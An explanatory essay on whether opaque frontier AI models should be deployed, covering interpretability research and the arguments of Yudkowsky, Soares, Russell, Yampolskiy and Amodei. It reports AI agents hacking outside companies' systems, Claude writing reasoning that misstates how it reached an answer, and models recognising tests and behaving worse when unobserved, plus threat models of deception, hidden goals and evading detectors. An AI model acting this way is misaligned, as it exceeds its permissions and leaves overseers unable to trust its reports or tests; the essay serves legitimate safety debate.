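# Whether lack of mechanistic understanding should bar deployment of frontier AI models

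## What it means to understand a model, and what a bar would cover

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 are examples from the second half of 2026. Developers sell access to such models and rely on them in their own work, although nobody can fully explain how the models produce their outputs. People disagree about whether this should stop developers from deploying them. Some think nobody should build systems that nobody understands. Others would allow deployment while research into the models' inner workings continues. Some would require more understanding as models become more capable and their uses more serious, and others think understanding is the wrong condition to set. Much of the disagreement depends on what "understand" means and which act a bar would forbid.

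### How training produces a model

A large language model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations that takes in text and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). The numbers that determine those operations are called weights. A large model has many billions of them, and they start out random. During training, a program feeds text through the network, compares each prediction with the token that came next, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After an enormous number of repetitions, the predictions are good. Further rounds of training then reward useful or well-behaved answers. No engineer writes a rule about grammar, chemistry or the capital of Texas during this process.

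Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that engineers choose the basic architecture, the broad type of data and the high-level training algorithm. He compares this to growing a plant, where the gardener picks the species and puts up a trellis but cannot predict the plant's exact shape. Alex Mallen of the safety organisation Redwood Research made the same comparison when he spoke to VandeHei and Allen (2026) for their Axios column, *Behind the Curtain*. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers need to design only the training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

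A developer has every weight in a model and can record every activation, which is a number the model computes from its weights on a particular input, but these numbers come without labels. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that other researchers had trained on modular addition, in which sums wrap round like the hours on a clock. The network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person would. The researchers knew the task, the data and the training code completely, but that knowledge did not reveal the method, which they worked out only in retrospect.

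Mechanistic understanding means knowing which internal computations produce a model's behaviour, well enough to predict the effect of changing them. Research aimed at this understanding is called mechanistic interpretability.

### Features, circuits and superposition

The obvious place to start understanding a model is the neuron, a single unit in one of the network's layers. In early work on image models, researchers found some neurons that responded to wheels and others that responded to cars, and they could see that the car neuron combined signals for wheels below with other visual signals. A feature is a pattern that stands for a concept, such as "wheel", and a circuit is a group of features that together carry out a step of computation.

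In language models, most neurons seemed to respond to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas, which researchers call polysemanticity. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) offered an explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They treated a feature as a direction in the space of activations, which may run across many neurons. If features 1 and 2 are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, and their directions are W₁ and W₂, the model's activations are x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, plus a similar term for any other feature present. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but the number that fit at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore store more concepts than it has neurons, which is called superposition. The drawback is interference, because switching on one feature looks a little like switching on others whose directions are not at exact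 right angles to it. Interference stays low when each feature is rarely active.

Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a very small network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. They said nobody knew how far this applied to real networks.

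A sparse autoencoder separates the mixture. It is a second network, trained on the activations of the first. It converts each set of activations into a much longer list of candidate features, only a few of which can be active at once, and rebuilds the original activations from those few. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept, which researchers name by looking at the texts that activate it. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model of the time, and that even a small model may hold a billion or more. Researchers can also strengthen or weaken a feature. When Anthropic amplified one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

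A probe is simpler. The researcher chooses a concept, gathers examples with and without it, and trains a simple classifier to distinguish them using only the model's activations. Probes are useful when the researcher knows what to look for, but they find only the property they were built to detect. Sharkey and colleagues also warn that probes detect correlations, so a probe may accurately detect a property from activations that play no part in causing the model's behaviour.

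In late 2026, two works from the interpretability company Goodfire challenged the view that neurons look tangled because of superposition. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, re-examined InceptionV1, the image model behind much of the early evidence, and attributed the apparent tangling to weak tools and faults in the model's architecture. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied an open language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of its neuron activations raised its prediction error by only 2.9 per cent, and short written descriptions of neurons predicted with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, measured against random text. They still found some neurons that were truly polysemantic. If these two works are right, researchers can study the network directly instead of a learned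 substitute. That would make the work easier, but a list of well-described neurons would still not explain what billions of weights do together.

### From Dallas to Austin

The best-known worked example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). When prompted with "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, answered "Austin". It might have worked this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

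To find out, they trained a replacement model with 30 million features. Its main part is a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but imitates what the neurons compute as well as what they represent. They then drew an attribution graph for this one prompt, showing which features drove which others, and grouped related features by hand. Features for Dallas drove features for Texas. The word "capital" drove a group that pushes the model towards naming a capital. Both routes met in a group that promotes the word "Austin".

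The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "name a capital" group barely changed, and the model produced other state capitals. When they suppressed the "name a capital" group, the model completed the sentence with something that was not a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from the same question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This last result is the most telling, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced it.

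For this prompt, there is good evidence that an intermediate "Texas" step exists and that the answer depends on it. But the graph also contains a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so "the model reasons from Dallas to Texas to Austin" is a simplification even here.

The method leaves much else unexplained. It takes as given the model's attention patterns, which move information from one word position to another, so it can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the sentence but not why the model moved it there. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) began to fill that gap a few months later in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. The replacement also fails to reproduce the original exactly, and the graph records the difference as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a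 quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successes capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work.

*ADAG* (2026), which presents a method for describing such graphs automatically, gives some idea of the clutter in them. It includes a similar trace of the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller open model. Many of the feature groups had labels about other states and their capitals and hardly affected the output. Intervening on a group labelled "western state capitals" left the probability of "Austin" at 96.5 per cent, while intervening on one labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered it to 52.7 per cent. Even for a question with a one-word answer, it takes experiments to determine which groups matter. The trace also has no bearing on how either model would respond to a request for malware.

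### Three standards of understanding

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. This definition is broad because either use is enough. Arguments about deployment rely on at least three different standards of understanding, and a model can meet one while failing another.

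The most demanding kind of understanding is a complete account of the network. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe the hope of reading a network like a computer program, with a description that holds in every context. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* sets the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. Elhage and colleagues explain that this would matter for safety because a claim that a model will never deliberately deceive anyone would ideally rest on showing that it has no circuit for doing so, which requires a list of all the features that could make up such a circuit. A complete list would also help with dangers nobody had thought of. But it might not be enough, because Turner and colleagues point out that the connections between even a perfect set of features would interfere with one another, so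 the weights could appear to show links that play no useful part in the computation.

A more modest standard is being able to detect or rule out specific faults, such as a tendency to lie or a hidden goal. Amodei describes the aim as a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, and says Anthropic aims to reliably detect most of them by 2027. The field's large corporate teams have moved towards this standard. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to solving particular problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic, towards monitoring activations and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour.

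Detecting a fault is very different from ruling one out. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a detection method that trains one copy of a model to turn activations into readable text and another to rebuild the activations from that text. Anthropic applied it to a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code. In 16 per cent of cases the text showed signs of evaluation awareness (recognition that this was probably a test), although Claude never mentioned it. Such a reading can alert a developer to a problem with the test, but readings are sometimes wrong, and one that shows nothing is even weaker evidence. Lindsey and colleagues wrote of their own 2025 method that failing to find problems could count only modestly towards a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use), because the method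 could easily have missed them.

The remaining standard is the ability to explain single decisions, such as why a model turned down a particular applicant. Amodei's example is mortgage assessment, where the law requires lenders to be able to explain their decisions. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish this from the question that motivates mechanistic interpretability, which is how a model solves a general class of problems. An older family of methods scores how much each part of an input contributed to an output. The Dallas graph also traces the steps in between, but a lender would need an explanation for every application, and the method works on only a quarter of prompts. Lenders can't rely on asking the model instead, because its explanation may not match how it reached the decision. Lindsey and colleagues traced a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from a target answer to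 find an intermediate value that would fit, then wrote out working that did not reflect this.

### Four acts a bar could cover

"Deployment" usually suggests release to the public, but a rule requiring some stated degree of mechanistic understanding could apply before or after release.

A bar could apply to training. Before a training run there are no weights to understand, so a rule could require understanding only of earlier models or of copies saved during the run. A developer can still hold back training separately from release. VandeHei and Allen report that OpenAI slowed its most advanced training to improve security after its agents attacked the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face, during a coding benchmark in July 2026.

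A bar could apply to internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. A model kept in-house can still do harm. Anthropic's *Alignment* research page lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions by Claude, some of which occurred during the company's internal use. A rule that applied only from public release would not cover those internal cases.

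A developer can release a model to the public either as a service, which it can monitor and withdraw, or by publishing the weights, which it cannot take back. A fault discovered after the weights are published is therefore much harder to contain.

Finally, a bar could cover only high-stakes uses, such as lending or medicine, and still allow the same model to be used for drafting emails. The burden of showing that the model is understood would then fall partly on the bank or hospital, which usually has no access to the weights of a model it rents. Amodei notes that opacity already keeps AI out of many such settings.

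The table gives a rough answer to whether a bar would stop today's frontier models, for each standard and act.

| Act | Complete account | Named faults | Reasons for single decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Yes; there are no weights to explain beforehand | Only if checks during the run find a fault | No; the model is not yet deciding cases |
| Internal deployment | Yes | Depends on the fault, and on whether a clean check is enough | Rarely |
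| Public release | Yes | Depends on the same things, with more users and misuses to consider | Not for most everyday uses |
| High-stakes use | Yes, though a much simpler model might pass | Depends on the faults that matter in that setting | Yes, where the user must give a true reason and cannot |

Someone who demands a complete account of a model therefore has little need to distinguish between the acts a bar would cover, since no frontier model would pass for any of them. For someone who asks about specific faults, the main difficulty is deciding how much to trust a check that finds none. A developer might reasonably accept such a check for a closely watched internal trial but not for publishing the weights.

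## The view that systems nobody understands should not be built

The best-known defence of this view is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. "It" is superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at most kinds of thinking. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), their central prediction is that whoever builds superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. *Book Review*, a long response to the book, explains that the title refers to something like present conditions and current techniques, not to every possible way of building superintelligence.

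The book is about future systems and, as Huntington (2026) notes in a review for *Family Medicine*, does not address current AI. Its argument therefore applies to a current frontier model only if that model is already able to cause an irreversible disaster, or if building it is a step towards one that is. Soares thinks building today's models is such a step. In September 2026 he wrote in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* that people must heed the warning signs immediately.

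Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, hold related views. They differ from Yudkowsky and Soares on important points, but the common argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers grow these systems through training instead of designing them, so nobody knows how they work inside.
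2. Training selects for behaviour and not for motives, and very different motives can produce the same behaviour.
3. If a sufficiently capable system has bad motives, the failure may be irreversible.
4. Developers therefore cannot learn to make such systems safe by trial and error.
5. Whoever wants to build such a system must first show that the risk is acceptably low.
6. Nobody can show this for a system that nobody understands.

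The conclusion is that nobody should build such a system yet. "Motive" here means whatever inside the system determines which outcomes it works towards, and need not involve feelings. Premise 6 often goes unstated, but without it the other five support a demand for safety, not for understanding in particular.

### Grown, not designed

Yudkowsky and Soares call their second chapter "Grown, Not Crafted". Their online supplement *Resources for Chapter 2* explains that AI systems are code running on computers but break many of the assumptions people make about human inventions. A second supplement, *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, compares them with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue also contained many numbers and produced more as it ran, but its engineers could have fully explained what every one meant and predicted with some confidence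 what changing it would do, because they had put each number there for a reason.

The same supplement describes an interpretability success that its two authors admired. In 2024, many chatbots answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, had recorded which texts most strongly activated each neuron in a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and had trained another model to summarise the results in English. When they asked Llama which number was bigger, some of the most active neurons were associated with the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. If 9.9 and 9.11 are dates or verses, 9.11 does come later. When the researchers suppressed those activations, Llama answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but observed that anyone could easily have fixed the same mistake in a five-line program.

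Yudkowsky and Soares guess that interpretability is between one fiftieth and one five-thousandth of the way to where it needs to be, a range too wide to be much use for planning. Premise 1 does not depend on their guess, and even people with opposite commercial interests accept the premise. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the UK Parliament that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known this was false, and one of the firm's partners later admitted that it was. Martin Wattenberg of Harvard also compares language models to plants in Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025). AFP's *Inner workings of AI an enigma* (2025) quotes Amodei, whose company sells these models, calling the lack of understanding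 "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology".

### Why good behaviour does not settle the motive

Premise 2 is more open to dispute. *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) supports it with an analogy to evolution. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches human ability in all areas.) Natural selection favoured only what left more copies of a person's genes, yet people do not pursue that goal. They want other things, which happened to lead to many descendants in the conditions their ancestors lived in. The difference became obvious once people had contraception.

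Models could behave equally well in training for different reasons. One might have the goal its developers intended, while another has a different goal that calls for the same outputs during training. A third might have worked out that its developers would otherwise change it. All three would get the same score, so the score would give the developers no reason to correct the second and third, which might behave very differently once they have new abilities or opportunities.

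The analogy shows that a selection process can miss the motive it seems to be selecting for, but not that training usually does. Evolution had no foresight and acted on genes, while developers choose the training data and can correct a model's weights far more directly. Yudkowsky anticipates this reply and answers that evolution is the only known case of such a process producing general intelligence. That is a reason to take the case seriously, although it is only one case.

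Russell reaches a similar worry without appealing to evolution. Since language models learn to imitate people, he expects them to pick up human-like objectives, but says nobody can tell which ones or when they might become active. In *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, Koch reports that Russell described later training as telling the model "good dog" or "bad dog". Russell cited transcripts in which a chatbot, aware that a child was suicidal, offered to keep the child company instead of suggesting a therapist. Such cases show that training can fail to produce the behaviour developers want. They are weaker evidence about motives, since a model with no goal could have produced the same words by imitation.

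### One try, and who has to prove what

Engineers normally make things safe by watching them fail. Yudkowsky objects that this works only if somebody survives to learn from the failure. He calls the first use of a system that could kill everyone the "first critical try". Developers can experiment freely on weaker systems before then, but he thinks some problems, such as a system deliberately looking safer than it is, will appear only at higher levels of ability. In a 2026 write-up of an interview with a safety researcher, Tom Reed says that developers who produce a weak model can notice and try again, but may be unable to undo a serious enough failure of alignment (making a system pursue the goals its developers intend). The researcher also expected existing experiments to become less informative once models outperform their human supervisors. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers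 to AI's Most Important Questions*, estimates a roughly 50 per cent chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone.

*We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) lists several events from 2026 that support part of this argument, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working in a secure test environment, and Google's disclosure that Gemini models had hacked three companies' systems in May. Neither developer had wanted its models to do this. But people discovered both incidents and could respond, so trial and error was still possible for these models. Premise 3 is a prediction that trial and error will stop being possible at some level of capability, though nobody knows which level.

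Premise 5 comes from Russell. In a *Written Statement* (2023) to a US Senate forum, he said that developers should have to demonstrate rigorously to regulators that a system is safe before releasing it, as makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants must. He accepted that "safe" was too vague to enforce. As a minimum, he proposed requiring proof that a system will not cross "red lines" by doing certain plainly unacceptable things, such as copying itself, breaking into other computers, revealing classified information or defaming real people. He called such proof necessary but not sufficient for safety. A system that crossed a red line would have to come off the market, and every copy of a system with public weights would need a built-in way for regulators to shut it down.

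Russell has since put a number on the risk he would accept. In February 2026, NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World* reported that he wanted governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence. In September, he responded to Amodei's call to slow AI development. According to InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026), whose title means "don't slow down, certify", he argued that a slower pace would not guarantee enough time for safety work. He compared AI to a new aircraft, which enters service when it has passed its tests and received a certificate, even if that takes more than a year. For loss of control over superintelligent systems, he suggested a limit of about one in 100 million a year. He said some company leaders put the risk at one in ten or one in five. Even spread over a decade, a one-in-ten risk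 would be about one in 100 a year, a million times his limit.

A limit that low helps to explain premise 6, because a developer could not realistically show by testing alone that a system meets it. If a system runs for *n* years without a disaster, and each year counts as an independent trial, the developer can be 95 per cent confident only that the yearly risk is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the risk is below one in 100 million would take about 300 million years. Running many copies at once would not solve the problem, because they would share the same weights and therefore any hidden fault. A system waiting for an opportunity to cause a disaster would pass every test until it had one. Aircraft makers do not need such long tests because they can calculate how an aircraft will behave from the behaviour of its parts. Russell says AI was once similar in this way, before deep learning replaced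 design by components with large-scale training.

He does not explicitly demand mechanistic understanding, though. A developer could in principle meet his standard by building a different kind of system that engineers can analyse.

### Why some would bar building as well as release

Russell's 2023 proposal applies before release, but Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop people from building superintelligence at all, because much of the danger they describe arises before a system is released.

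One reason to bar building such systems, and not just releasing them, is that a rule about release would not cover internal deployment. The Hugging Face attack came from inside OpenAI's testing. Yudkowsky imagines a more capable system gaining unauthorised internet access and taking over enough machines to build something even smarter.

Somebody could also steal the weights as soon as they exist. Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026) reports Russell's view that users could strip out the safeguards from models whose weights developers publish, and that nobody can contain the software after distribution. A stolen copy would be just as hard to recall, and a thief could use it to do harm even if the model itself had no bad motives.

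The remaining reason is that in some kinds of training, the system is already operating while developers are still trying to correct it. The model acts, often with software tools, and a program scores the result. Yudkowsky says nobody can train a lethally dangerous system to be safe by letting it act and then penalising it if it kills people. Developers would have to correct the system while its abilities are at a safe level and hope that the corrections still work at a dangerous one.

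Nobody can study a fully trained model before training it, so a bar on training can require understanding only of earlier models or partly trained copies. If Yudkowsky is right that new problems appear with new abilities, even a complete account of last year's model would be limited evidence about next year's. A regulator would have to decide how much a new model could differ from one that people already understand.

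### What would lift the bar

Yudkowsky thinks understanding is necessary because a system capable of deception could choose outputs that make it look safe. He also thinks understanding is not enough. If a company's researchers looked inside a model and found it planning to kill people, they would know not to run it, but they would not know how to build an equally capable one without such a plan. If the company shut the model down, a less careful competitor might build its own version two years later.

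He adds that using the detector as a training signal could make matters worse. Penalising a model whenever the detector finds a bad plan favours models with fewer bad plans, but also models whose bad plans are harder to detect. Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless support interpretability research and once urged a large foundation to spend a billion dollars on it.

Yudkowsky sets a low standard for success. In *AGI Ruin* he says he would accept a powerful system that did one enormously useful task with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. Russell's limit is far stricter. Yudkowsky is pessimistic because he thinks current methods would fail to meet even the lower standard. He does think the problem is solvable, and says that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months.

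Yampolskiy thinks the condition may be impossible to meet. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) defines unexplainability as the impossibility of explaining certain decisions in a way that is both 100 per cent accurate and comprehensible, and incomprehensibility as the impossibility of any human completely understanding a fully accurate explanation of certain decisions. His example is a network that uses a hundred facts about an applicant to decide on a mortgage. An explanation that includes all hundred facts and every weight is accurate but useless, because it is a copy of the model. An explanation that mentions only the two most important facts is easy to follow but leaves out 98 others that contributed and might have changed the result.

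He supports the general claim with a result about data compression. He says a useful explanation must be shorter than the full model while keeping everything relevant to the decision. There are 2^*N* strings of *N* bits but only 2^*N* − 1 strings of all shorter lengths combined, so no method can shorten every *N*-bit string without losing information. If decisions are like these strings, some have no shorter explanation.

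The mathematics is correct, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Yampolskiy draws. It shows that some strings cannot be shortened, but not that the decisions people care about are among them. Trained networks have structure that random strings lack. Safety also may not require a complete explanation. An engineer can know that a bridge will hold without accounting for every atom in it. Similarly, proving that a model will never copy itself might require understanding only part of the model, though nobody knows how to produce such a proof for a frontier model.

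Yampolskiy later applied these ideas to control in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), and SciTechDaily reports his conclusion that people should not develop AI without proof that they can control it. Nautilus' *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* similarly rejects merely probabilistic confidence when the stakes are so high. But it acknowledges that confidence in mathematical proofs is also only probabilistic. If even a proof falls short, no evidence could satisfy the standard. Russell's threshold of one in 100 million is extremely demanding, but a regulator could at least specify what would meet it.

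The Statement on Superintelligence, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Its signatories include Russell and the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. In a US poll released alongside the statement, 64 per cent of respondents opposed developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

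The statement covers development, so a company could not comply by keeping a superintelligent system in-house. It does not cover less capable models, however poorly people understand them. Its two conditions are scientific agreement on safety and public support, and neither mentions understanding. Scientists might agree that a system was safe because they could explain it or because they trusted other evidence. Without public support, a system that every expert considered safe could still remain prohibited. Russell says the proposal is not a ban "in the usual sense" because it only requires adequate safety measures, but it would have the same effect on a developer for as long as the conditions were unmet.

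### Animals, colleagues and brains

A common objection is that if lack of understanding were enough reason to forbid a system, it would also seem to be enough reason to forbid employing people. People ride horses, hire colleagues and trust surgeons without being able to explain what happens in any of their brains, and they take some drugs whose mechanism nobody knows. Yampolskiy himself grants that people are "black boxes". He cites split-brain experiments in which people made up reasons for what they had done, and notes that most people cannot explain how they recognise a face.

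Defenders can answer that premise 1 is meant to be read with the other premises, and that the argument concerns systems that people cannot stop or learn from afterwards. If a horse throws its rider, other people can catch it, and riders can draw on thousands of years of experience. Colleagues, auditors and courts can usually limit the serious damage a dishonest employee can do. Ralston (2026), in *Stop!*, reverses the animal comparison, arguing that people have no fear of a chimpanzee takeover because chimpanzees are less intelligent, and that with superintelligence, people would be in the chimpanzees' position. He adds that an AI system could run as millions of identical copies.

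Yudkowsky also replies that people can predict one another because they have similar minds, while an AI's thoughts are "utterly alien". This reply is less convincing. He was writing about GPT-3, and researchers have since found recognisable concepts inside language models, including the "Texas" step between Dallas and Austin. Russell, by contrast, worries that models will absorb human goals. Familiar concepts do not establish that a model has familiar motives, but they weaken a reply that depends on its thoughts being completely alien.

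The few heads of state who can order the use of nuclear weapons are a harder human case, because nobody can explain their brains either. The possible harm is enormous and irreversible, so the size of the stakes alone cannot justify treating AI differently. Defenders of the view can reply that people have long experience of how leaders behave, and that many regard this concentration of power as dangerous too. Both points seem right, but the first implies that experience of behaviour can justify some trust without mechanistic understanding. The argument then depends on the claim that no comparable experience exists for superintelligence, and that nobody could safely acquire it.

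### The premise a critic must reject

Critics have disputed several parts of the argument. Kraus (2025) reviewed the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists other critiques, including one by Joe Carlsmith on how human-like an AI's motives need to be for safety and *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. The charge of unfalsifiability has some force against premise 3, because if good behaviour by weaker systems never counts as evidence about stronger ones, it is hard to say what evidence would be reassuring. Premise 2 is easier to test, because researchers can train a model to have a hidden goal and see whether its behaviour reveals that goal.

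A critic who wants only to defend the release of today's models can reject premise 3 for those models, because their failures have been serious but not irreversible. The critic has to make this case again for each new model, and it gets weaker as models become more capable.

Others accept the danger but not the conclusion. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith 2026) reports that he also said there was not yet a plan to align superintelligence, but that he believed Anthropic was trying its best. Someone with these beliefs could reject premise 5 by arguing that a careful developer who stops will leave the work to careless ones. Yudkowsky agrees that restraint by a few powerful developers would only buy time, so he thinks a halt would have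 to be worldwide.

A critic who objects specifically to requiring understanding needs to reject premise 6. The critic can agree that superintelligence might kill everyone, and that its builder must first show that it will not, but argue that tests, monitoring and limits on what the system can access could provide the evidence. The critic then has to explain why that evidence would be reliable for a system that can recognise a test and adjust its behaviour. Anthropic's finding that Claude can recognise an evaluation without saying so suggests that developers already face this problem.

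## The view that developers may deploy while they work on interpretability

Amodei shares many of the worries that lead others to call for a halt, including that a model might behave well only because it recognises a test, but he reaches a different conclusion. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), he argues that nobody can stop AI progress but that people can influence the order in which developers build things. In his view, the urgent task is to understand how models work internally before they become overwhelmingly powerful, and developers can continue to build and sell models in the meantime.

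### A race between two technologies

Amodei starts by claiming that opacity underlies many of the risks of AI, and his main examples are deception and power-seeking. He compares looking for them without seeing inside the model to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may be informative, but nobody should rely on it. He argues that opacity also makes misuse harder to prevent, because developers can discover jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) only by trial and error. If they could see what a model knows, they might be able to block jailbreaks systematically.

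Opacity also makes the danger hard to establish. In 2025 Amodei said the arguments that AI would seek power were vague, and that he could sympathise both with people who found them compelling and with people who found them laughable. He thought interpretability was the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence.

*The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) explains what examining a model's internals could add to testing. A watch may tick normally although it is about to break down, and someone who opens it may find the weak part. Similarly, a developer who understands a model's mechanisms could in principle deduce what it would do in a situation that nobody can stage. The essay also describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers altered a test model's internals so that it believed nobody was evaluating it, and it behaved worse. This result, which required access to the model's internals,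 is good evidence that ordinary tests can be too reassuring.

Amodei also argued in 2025 that such access can become much more useful. He would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years interpretability will reliably diagnose problems even in very advanced models, which he calls a "brain scan". He based this partly on an exercise in which a red team deliberately gave a model a fault, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in tasks, and several blue teams tried to identify it. More than one blue team succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. The exercise showed that people can find a planted fault, but it did not show that they needed interpretability to do so.

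Very powerful AI may arrive before interpretability matures. Amodei thought a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, meaning millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. Such systems would be central to the economy and national security and would act with great autonomy, so he considers it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work.

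Five to ten years from April 2025 is 2030 to 2035, so if both forecasts were right, the brain scan would arrive three to nine years after the systems that most need it. Amodei does not conclude that developers must wait. He says the matter is not all-or-nothing, because each advance in interpretability improves developers' chances of finding a problem. He therefore wants to speed up interpretability and, if possible, give it more time to develop.

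### Disclosure and chip controls

In 2025 Amodei opposed any law requiring companies to scan their models, at least at that stage, because it was not clear what the law should require. In January 2026 he added that rigid rules can create "safety theater", meaning tests that waste time without making anyone safer. He cited Anthropic's experience with its voluntary safety policy, in which lines that had seemed important in advance later looked silly.

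Amodei proposed instead that the law require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from one another, and the public could see which were behaving more responsibly. But companies would decide what goes into their own disclosures. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei's later admission about Anthropic's reports, which run to hundreds of pages: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". His remedy is to let outside evaluators work inside the companies.

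He also proposed restricting exports of advanced chips to China. He believed that well-enforced controls could give democratic countries a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it to work on interpretability before building the most powerful systems. That lead is shorter than even the smallest gap between his two forecasts, so it could be enough only if powerful AI arrived later than his earliest dates or interpretability matured faster than he was willing to bet.

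Amodei has since moved towards binding rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from later in 2026, he says the risks are now clear enough to justify going beyond transparency. He compares frontier models to aircraft and proposes that qualified third parties test them for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. Anthropic's policy framework would similarly require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks and to engage external evaluators.

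None of this amounts to an understanding requirement, a rule that a model may be built, used or released only if its developer shows a stated degree of mechanistic understanding. Amodei's list of four mandatory tests does not include interpretability, so a model could pass them all even if nobody could explain how it worked.

### Reasons for releasing models in the meantime

One reason to keep releasing models is that delay withholds their benefits. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, a long delay would lead to many deaths that AI could have prevented. But most of these benefits would come from systems more capable than today's, and those are the systems whose opacity worries him most. Current models that draft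 documents or write code have smaller benefits, and most of their risks are smaller too.

Developers also point to their competitors. Amodei calls stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because if one company does not build it, others will do so almost as quickly, and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue. Employees of several AI companies wrote in a 2026 open letter, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reprinted in his newsletter, that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that capabilities might advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems.

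Every developer, including a careless one, can use this argument. It explains why one company would achieve little by stopping alone. But it doesn't give the public a reason to accept the result when no company stops, so it is better used to support a rule that binds all of them.

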